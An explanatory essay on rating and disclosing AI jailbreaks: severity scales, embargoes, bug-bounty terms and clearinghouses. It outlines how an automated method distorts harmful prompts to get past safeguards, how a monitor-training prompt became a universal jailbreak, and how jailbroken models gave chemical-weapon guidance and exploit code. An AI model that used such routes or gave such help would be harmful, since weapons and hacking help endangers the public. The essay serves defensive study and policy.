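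The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers only the reported technique. Anthropic gave no figure for attackers who adapt the technique to the new classifier. It said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not claim this.

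### The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws Amazon had reported. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said that the jailbreak had only unlocked requests in Fable 5's "safety margin". The classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones, and a jailbreak that unlocks only those probably harmless requests does little damage.

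Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying such a standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and as of 12 June the company had received only verbal evidence. Resilient Cyber describes the concern as a straightforward matter of national security, since a jailbreak that let malicious people use a frontier model for offensive hacking would be dangerous. There is a reasonable case for caution, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and a jailbreak that went far enough could have given anyone the abilities Anthropic was reserving for trusted partners. Three days after the release, the government may not have been able to tell how far this one went.

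Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the particular findings in Amazon's report were little use to an attacker. They are weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something more dangerous with a different codebase. The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work, since exploit development is on the list of activities Fable 5 should block, which Anthropic published a few days later.

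AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous when they target high-risk fields, and says that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

The outcome of the dispute doesn't settle who was right. The government may have lifted the controls because the new classifier reassured it, or because it decided that the danger had been small. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same flaws. So if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the fix took little away from attackers.

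### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic said the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, so developers did not know which reports were urgent and governments did not know when to act. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only hacking and related misuse. It has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4).

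A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain measures how far one success takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

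Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. The score is high for a prompt that works the first time and low for one that needs skilled adjustment and many retries.

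Discoverability is the axis that counts obscurity. It measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes three grades: the technique is already public, a standard red-team effort could find it, or it requires specialist work or confidential reporting. (A red team attacks a system in order to test it.)

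The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. If a jailbreak has zero capability gain, the rater assigns CJS-0 without scoring the rest. For all other jailbreaks, the calculated level is a minimum. The rater can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, or if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. The second reason partly answers AI Frontiers' objection about narrow jailbreaks.

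Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them:

log(total harm) = log(harm per use) + log(number of uses)

The scale needs a separate rule for jailbreaks that add nothing to an attacker's abilities. Such a jailbreak multiplies the harm by zero, and zero has no logarithm. Without the rule, it could get a high rating just by being public and easy to use. Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", so the formula is a guide to the scale's structure and not a way to calculate harm.

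By Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's jailbreak provided no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0. The government could have accepted the scale and still disagreed with that rating if it believed the technique could do more than Amazon had demonstrated.

### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three examples in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that many Java programs use.

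The first two examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The capability gain is large, because the jailbreak gives the attacker a way into many systems whose owners don't know they are exposed. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so attackers no longer need the model to find it. The capability gain is therefore zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three examples.

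A jailbreak's severity rating rises if the jailbreak becomes widely known, because more attackers can use it. But the rating falls if the software flaw it reveals becomes widely known, because attackers no longer need the jailbreak to find that flaw.

The rating covers only what the jailbreak adds, so a lower rating does not mean that the software flaw has become less dangerous. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a flaw can increase enormously once it is public.

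The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. If one developer sells a capable model that is easy to jailbreak, attackers can already use it, so a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model provides no capability gain. This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains today, but if several developers relied on the same argument, each could rate its own weaknesses as informational because the others' models had weaknesses too.

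### One jailbreak scored twice

Suppose a researcher spends an afternoon testing a chatbot and finds a short prompt that gets it to do many kinds of expert-level hacking. The prompt nearly always works on the first try. The researcher tells only the developer, but a month later someone posts the prompt on a public forum, and the developer still has no fix.

| Axis | While confidential | Once public |
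|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | Maximum | Maximum |
| Ease of weaponization | Maximum | Maximum |
| Discoverability | 0 | Maximum |
| Total | The maximum minus all the discoverability points | The maximum, so CJS-4 |

The chatbot gives the same help in both columns, and only the number of people who can ask for it has changed. Greater discoverability raises a jailbreak's level only if its earlier total was close enough to the next boundary. After publication, a jailbreak that takes skill to use could also gain points for ease of weaponization if someone builds it into a tool.

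It makes sense for the total to rise as an attack becomes better known, but one axis in four may give publicity too little weight. In the earlier made-up example, an attack spread from 10 people to 10,000, a thousandfold increase. If each level on the scale were five times as serious as the one below, that increase would equal about 4.3 levels, which is more than the whole scale. Total harm would probably rise less than a thousandfold, since the most dangerous users may be among the first to learn of an attack. Even so, a sum of four scores can't show how much publicity matters in some cases.

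### "Hard to find" and "kept confidential"

The discoverability axis combines two kinds of obscurity. Anthropic gives a 0 both to a technique that takes specialists months to find and to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Few attackers are likely to have either technique today. The first should be hard to rediscover for a while, but if the second is easy to find, confidentiality won't stop someone else from finding it soon.

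The researcher found the prompt in the example in an afternoon, so other people could probably find it soon. But while it is confidential, it has the same discoverability score as a jailbreak that took a team four months.

Under Anthropic's wording, this prompt could score either the maximum or 0. A technique gets the maximum if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A prompt found in an afternoon and reported only to the developer could meet both conditions. The rater would have to decide which matters more, and careful raters could disagree.

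Anthropic plans to use the rating to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. It says it will immediately start deploying preliminary protections for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. A low score for confidential reports could lead a developer to put off the repair while few attackers know the technique. The rating would then rise after publication, when there was less time to act. A low score could also tempt a finder who wants a quick fix to publish, since publication would raise the rating.

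There is still a good argument for counting confidentiality. If one jailbreak is on a public forum and an equally capable one is in a private report, a developer should usually fix the public one first. Governments also need to know whether attackers already have a technique before deciding on something as drastic as a recall.

A rater could keep both pieces of information by giving two scores, one for how many people can use the technique now and one for how much work someone else would need to find it. While confidential, the example would score low on both, because few people would have the prompt and others could find it with little work. The developer would know that it had time to repair the flaw, but perhaps not much.

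Confidentiality can also be hard to judge. A technique from Amazon's researchers reached the government and led to a worldwide suspension without their having to post it on a forum. A rater who relies on a trusted reporter to keep quiet has to consider who else has seen the report.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports that the Forum wants a common way to measure attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

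The framework has four ratings, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe severity, or how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe likelihood, or how easily someone could find the jailbreak and use it. Severity and likelihood are added to give a combined rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other ratings can raise or lower the result, and the framework doesn't cover jailbreaks with no capability gain.

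| Rating | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | Forum's framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain, top score | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts | Cyberattack abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope, top score | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without a redesign |
| Ease of use, bottom score | A lot of skilled effort | Needs experts to steer it |
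| Ease of discovery, bottom score | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Needs costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Ease of discovery, top score | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Anyone can look it up |

The most important difference here is the bottom score for discovery. Tom's Hardware describes a 0 as depending on what the search requires and doesn't mention confidentiality, so the prompt that took an afternoon to find would not get a 0 just because the researcher kept quiet. It might get a 2 while it was confidential and a 3 once it was public. With top marks for everything else, its four ratings would total 11 and then 12. A jailbreak that took months of expensive searching would go from 9 to 12 once public.

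This separates the two jailbreaks better than Anthropic's axis does, but it hardly distinguishes an easy jailbreak that only the developer knows about from one that thousands of people already use.

Rating severity and likelihood separately also lets readers see why a combined rating changed. When someone publishes a jailbreak, its likelihood rises but its severity stays the same. A reader who sees only the combined rating can't distinguish a severe jailbreak that is hard to find from a moderate one that is widely known.

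0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems, sets out a score that leaves obscurity out altogether:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F is the average quality of the harmful output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has an average output quality of 80% scores 6.95. The score doesn't depend on how many people know the jailbreak. This keeps it stable, but a developer would need other information to decide what to fix first.

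The Forum invited comments on its framework until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. It also said that a 0 means developers should handle a jailbreak through their ordinary policies and security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The warning is useful because a label such as "informational" can make a report easy to dismiss. Grok's developer used the same word when it closed several reports of prompt injection.

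### What software ratings suggest

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many decided what to repair first using its basic scores, which do not show whether anyone is attacking a flaw. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision system based on more of the circumstances.

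Security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would measure obscurity better than a single discoverability score, because it would have to include both the people who already know a technique and those likely to find it. To make this forecast, developers would need data on how often past confidential jailbreaks appeared elsewhere, and nobody seems to have published such data.

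Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that Anthropic's four axes ignore where people use a model. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. A developer that sells one model to thousands of customers can't give each a separate rating, so the customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most didn't adjust their CVSS scores either.

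Resilient Cyber's author also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. The Forum's framework spreads control among several companies, but they are all developers. The newsletter's author would prefer a scale run by an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, though its other members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies.

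Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect, but says an approximate common measure is still worth having. It has asked academics, governments and other companies to criticise the draft. An independent rater would reduce the conflict of interest, but would need access to the unprotected model and to confidential reports to judge capability gain and discoverability. Each person given that access would make the reports a little less confidential.

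## Who should be told about a new attack, and when

Someone who finds a new attack on an AI system can keep quiet, tell one developer, tell every affected developer, or publish it. A finder who tells several developers usually asks for an embargo, an agreement that nobody will discuss the attack publicly until a set date.

| Choice | Who gains time | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | The finder, and anyone else who has found the attack | Everyone the attack could harm, with no developer working on a repair |
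| Tell one developer | That developer | Its users until the repair, and other companies' users for longer |
| Tell all affected developers under an embargo | All of those developers | Users until each repair, and people who run old downloaded copies |
| Publish in full | Nobody, since attackers and developers hear at the same time | Everyone until each repair, though some users can take precautions |

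Telling one developer works well for an attack on a single product, such as EchoLeak, but badly for a jailbreak that gets past several companies' safeguards. After the first company fixes its chatbot, an attacker can use the same jailbreak on another company's, so the public is hardly safer.

An embargo can cover all the companies, but more people then know the secret. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the deadline, the secret would get out about 10% of the time with five organisations and about 64% of the time with fifty. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two leaks within about a month, both of flaws reported by the research firm Calif. In October, details of a flaw in the programming language PHP leaked, and PHP's maintainers had to rush out a release. On 17 November, Calif said that a flaw in Java had leaked too.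 Oracle and OpenJDK, which maintain Java, released fixes that afternoon. The embargo was still useful even though it failed, because they probably could not have released fixes that quickly without earlier notice.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

Publication, or the threat of it, gives a developer a reason to act on reports it could otherwise set aside. Grok's developer, for example, set several aside by closing them as "Informational".

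Publication also lets users protect themselves. The Java flaw affects only servers with certain recent processors, and owners who can't update can switch off the faulty component when they start Java. A company that hears about a new prompt injection can disconnect its AI assistant from email until there is a fix. This argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. A prompt injection usually harms the user, but a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon could harm anyone, including people who have no setting they can change to protect themselves.

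Other developers and researchers can also use a published attack to test their own defences, often without the exact prompt. Calif published an explanation of the Java flaw but held back its exploits for specific applications. Each target needs a custom setup, so an attacker who reads the explanation still has a lot of work to do. A finished jailbreak prompt leaves the attacker much less to do, so it is more important to separate a description of the technique from the prompt.

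The case for withholding a new attack is strongest when the flaw would be slow or impossible to fix and a single success could do great harm. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, to help them fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. If the reports are right, some people who would copy a published jailbreak are dangerous. However, withholding a jailbreak does not stop such a group from finding others itself.

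Delaying disclosure achieves less when the developer can't recall the model. On 6 August 2025, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced on X that he had broken the safeguards of OpenAI's new open-weight models. He went public even though OpenAI had just started a $500,000 challenge inviting researchers to report new risks, according to Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). A private report might have helped OpenAI train its next models, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

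### Whether software's disclosure rules suit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against simply adopting the disclosure rules of software security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but they argued that nobody can assume the same of AI research. They said that which side benefits more depends partly on whether each would have got the knowledge anyway, whether attackers can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and get it to the people who need it. Software makers can often write a patch, but AI research may make possible misuse that no patch prevents.

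Their paper covers AI research in general, and most of the evidence on jailbreaks came later. Some of that evidence supports their caution. Many people can use a jailbreak just by pasting it, and retraining a model makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

However, it can be easier to get a repair to users of a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers than to users of ordinary software. Owners of affected Java servers have to replace Java everywhere it runs, including the copies packaged inside other applications, and Hackaday notes that common scanning tools won't find this flaw. The warning fits open-weight models best, because their repairs are incomplete and hard to deliver.

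Software has also lost some of the advantage that Shevlane and Dafoe saw in it. So many patches arrive that users struggle to keep up. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, reported that Microsoft's September update fixed a record of roughly 972 flaws, up from 570 in July. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and about a hundred other organisations had recently warned in an open letter that the time available for patching was shrinking.

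The contrast between software and AI is therefore a poor guide by itself. Someone who finds an attack would do better to ask who its victims are, whether they can protect themselves, and whether the developer can update every copy of the system.

### How long an embargo should last

For more than a decade, people who report software flaws have commonly given the maker 90 days before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, helped establish this deadline. It also used to wait 30 days after a patch so that users could install it, but it is now dropping that wait and will publish 90 days after its report whether or not there is a fix. It will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

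Project Zero's reason is that language models let attackers find flaws very quickly. It now assumes, as a rough approximation, that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears. The team finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic, which also reports flaws in other organisations' software, is making a similar change. For reports from January 2027, it will wait 30 days before publishing serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. It argues that if one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too.

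Under the earlier model of rediscovery, the strength of this argument depends on how quickly others find the same flaw. With a hundred times the search effort implied by RAND's yearly figure, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw is about 77% within 90 days, but only about 38% within 30 days. The shorter deadline would therefore make it much less likely that attackers had the flaw while users knew nothing about it. At RAND's original rate, the chance would fall only from about 1.5% to 0.5%, a small benefit for giving the developer 60 fewer days.

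Short deadlines also have drawbacks. Hackaday cites a Reuters report that experts and US officials think rushed patches caused recent outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. A rushed repair to a chatbot could block legitimate requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. But the company that runs a chatbot can reverse a bad repair for everyone, which is harder with software on millions of separate machines.

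Jailbreaks also need a different rule for what happens when the deadline passes. Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days even if the maker has not fixed it. Doing the same would be reckless for a jailbreak that still gets a model to help with biological weapons. The finder could instead publish that the jailbreak exists, which products it affects and how long each developer has known about it. That would keep much of the pressure on developers to fix it without giving attackers the prompt.

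### What developers let people report

In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, found that many AI companies offered no official way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, but required a non-disclosure agreement.

| Developer and subject | How outsiders could report a jailbreak in August 2026 | Main restriction or limit |
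|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | NDA; no outside disclosure without consent |
| Anthropic, the same weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | NDA; consent needed even after a repair |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | Finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a form for unlawful content | No way to describe the jailbreak method |
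| SpaceXAI | An email address | No guarantee of a reply |
| Meta | No disclosure programme that covers jailbreaks | |

Both bounties' agreements are broad. Anthropic's covers jailbreaks the company has already resolved, and OpenAI's includes "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The essay contrasts them with older practice in software security, where an embargo lasted a few months and the finder could still tell other affected companies in private. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid for the work.

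The agreements cause the most trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose someone finds a way to get help with biological weapons from both Claude and Gemini. If they report it through Anthropic's bounty, they might be unable to tell Google, because it isn't clear that the NDA allows this. But they have no official way to tell Anthropic without joining the bounty.

Anthropic's separate programme for hacking requires no NDA and explicitly allows people to report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open because of pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, rather than because hacking is less dangerous. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a jailbreak for a biological weapon calls for more secrecy. That would justify keeping the prompt and the harmful answers confidential, but it doesn't explain why a finder shouldn't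 be allowed to tell another affected developer, or to say after the repair that there had been a problem.

The finder also takes a legal risk. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and companies' promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover it, because many exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Some capable people may decide not to take part. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, comments on Hacker News were largely critical, and one interested user said that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. A few forum comments aren't enough to tell how many researchers stay away.

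Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others may publish out of frustration. Hackaday reports that a researcher who goes by Nightmare Eclipse and has a long-running public quarrel with Microsoft recently published another Windows flaw without warning. Microsoft said it had seen no attacks using the flaw.

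### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google says that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Users who press it get no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google states that it may take no action. Both are for reporting a particular answer, so neither suits someone who wants to explain a technique that produces thousands of harmful answers.

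The two authors argue that repairs need not take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments partly support them, but did not include attackers who adapted to the retrained classifier. Google may be right that a lasting solution will take years, but a narrower repair could still stop most people who copy a known prompt.

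A company can't begin even a slow repair until somebody there learns about the problem. Google's argument could justify refusing to promise a deadline or pay a bounty, but it is a weak reason not to have a form for reporting jailbreaks.

Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid such reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might not document their models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence in court. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but later withdrew its support. This suggests that companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Companies could also fail to respond because they have too few staff or a low opinion of jailbreak reports.

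Companies that do accept reports usually grade them without publishing their criteria. They have an incentive to give low grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, and he says they listen to its findings but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit if people who find them were treated better. Others can check their account of the published terms more easily than their account of private conversations.

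### A jailbreak found by accident

Barton-Cooper encountered these gaps himself. In August 2025 he was working at MATS on monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly misbehaving. The monitors needed examples of misbehaviour to learn from, so he wrote a prompt that made language models produce them. He planned to publish the code, including that prompt.

On 9 September he wondered whether someone could misuse it. Two or three hours of changes turned the prompt into a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. About three days later, he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried, without changes for each model. If he had published the code as planned, anyone who read it could have reached the same result in a few hours, and no developer would have been warned.

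He began contacting the affected companies that month, through official channels where he could find them and personal contacts otherwise. In October he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

In 2026 he published the results but not the prompt. He had tested it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 harmful requests about weapons and hacking. The prompt succeeded between 84% and 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models. Three newer Anthropic models gave no fully harmful answers, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro gave them to nearly every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its reasoning set to low, gave them to 34%. Another language model graded the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the large differences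 between companies resemble those on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

Some developers had fixed the weakness by then, and others had released new models that still had it. Grok was among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025 but later became much more resistant. SpaceXAI may have acted on the email without replying, or its general safeguards may have improved. Without a reply, the finder can't tell whether the report helped.

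Barton-Cooper judged a limited account safe to publish because other researchers had already documented every technique in the prompt. He described the techniques only in general terms and offered a fuller version to affected developers and government AI safety institutes. He recognised that even a list of vulnerable models could help attackers choose a target. The list also let customers and policymakers find out which companies had left a serious weakness open, which they could not have learned from the confidential reports.

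Withholding the prompt did not keep the underlying idea from other people. Pliny the Liberator separately developed a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 using similar techniques, and posted it shortly after Barton-Cooper had found his. One case can't show how often attacks are rediscovered, but it supports the expectation that combinations of published techniques will not stay secret for long. It also makes a year of silence harder to justify than it would be for a technique nobody else was likely to find.

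### Sending reports to a central body

If one organisation collected jailbreak reports, someone who found a jailbreak could report it once and reach every affected developer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US government do this through CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. They would then judge the severity, share the information within government and authorise publication.

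CNAS also wants the two agencies to meet developers every month, because the balance between attack and defence can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak in its newest defences. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated method that works from a model's responses alone. The method adds random distortions to harmful prompts until some get through, then removes the distortions step by step while improving the attack to keep the proportion that get through high. CNAS says the method made jailbreaks much easier to discover.

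Government agencies could alert several rival companies at once and would have the expertise to judge dangerous answers. But if agencies had to authorise publication, developers would be under less pressure to act, since a finder would need permission to publish even if a developer did nothing. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it could sometimes have a reason to keep an attack secret and use it. Developers may also be wary after a jailbreak report led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5, and those outside the United States would have less reason to cooperate.

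Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, passed them to the affected companies and arranged embargoes that end in a public notice. No single company can suppress a report indefinitely. The proposed clearinghouse would also check who is submitting reports, grade jailbreaks by a common standard and pay rewards from a fund supplied by the developers.

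Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities took a small step in this direction in July 2026, when they released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It gives people somewhere to report a flaw when a company has no channel of its own. AI Frontiers describes the project as early-stage, and the tool relies on developers choosing to respond. SpaceXAI, for example, didn't answer Barton-Cooper's message and could ignore one from CERT/CC too, though ignoring an established institution might be more embarrassing.

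The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, so a company that receives a report of a jailbreak can warn the others faster than if the finder had to contact each one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a warning reached anyone. The agreement doesn't directly warn developers outside the Forum, and those with the weakest safeguards may need the warning most.

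Developers could fix some of the problems without waiting for a new institution. The two authors propose NDAs that protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let finders report attacks to governments and other affected companies. Finders could also describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. The authors also want year-round reporting channels, published grading criteria and appeals to an independent expert. Under these terms, a company couldn't hide that someone had found a weapons jailbreak, though it could still keep the jailbreak itself secret from the public.

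A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which an intruder could use against every company that had not finished fixing its models. It could reduce that danger by storing prompts separately from the names of vulnerable models and deleting prompts it no longer needs. But it could also collect data that no single developer has. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish how long each company takes to fix its models. It could also count how often different people report the same technique. This would give the first direct estimate of how quickly others rediscover a jailbreak and help set the length of an embargo.
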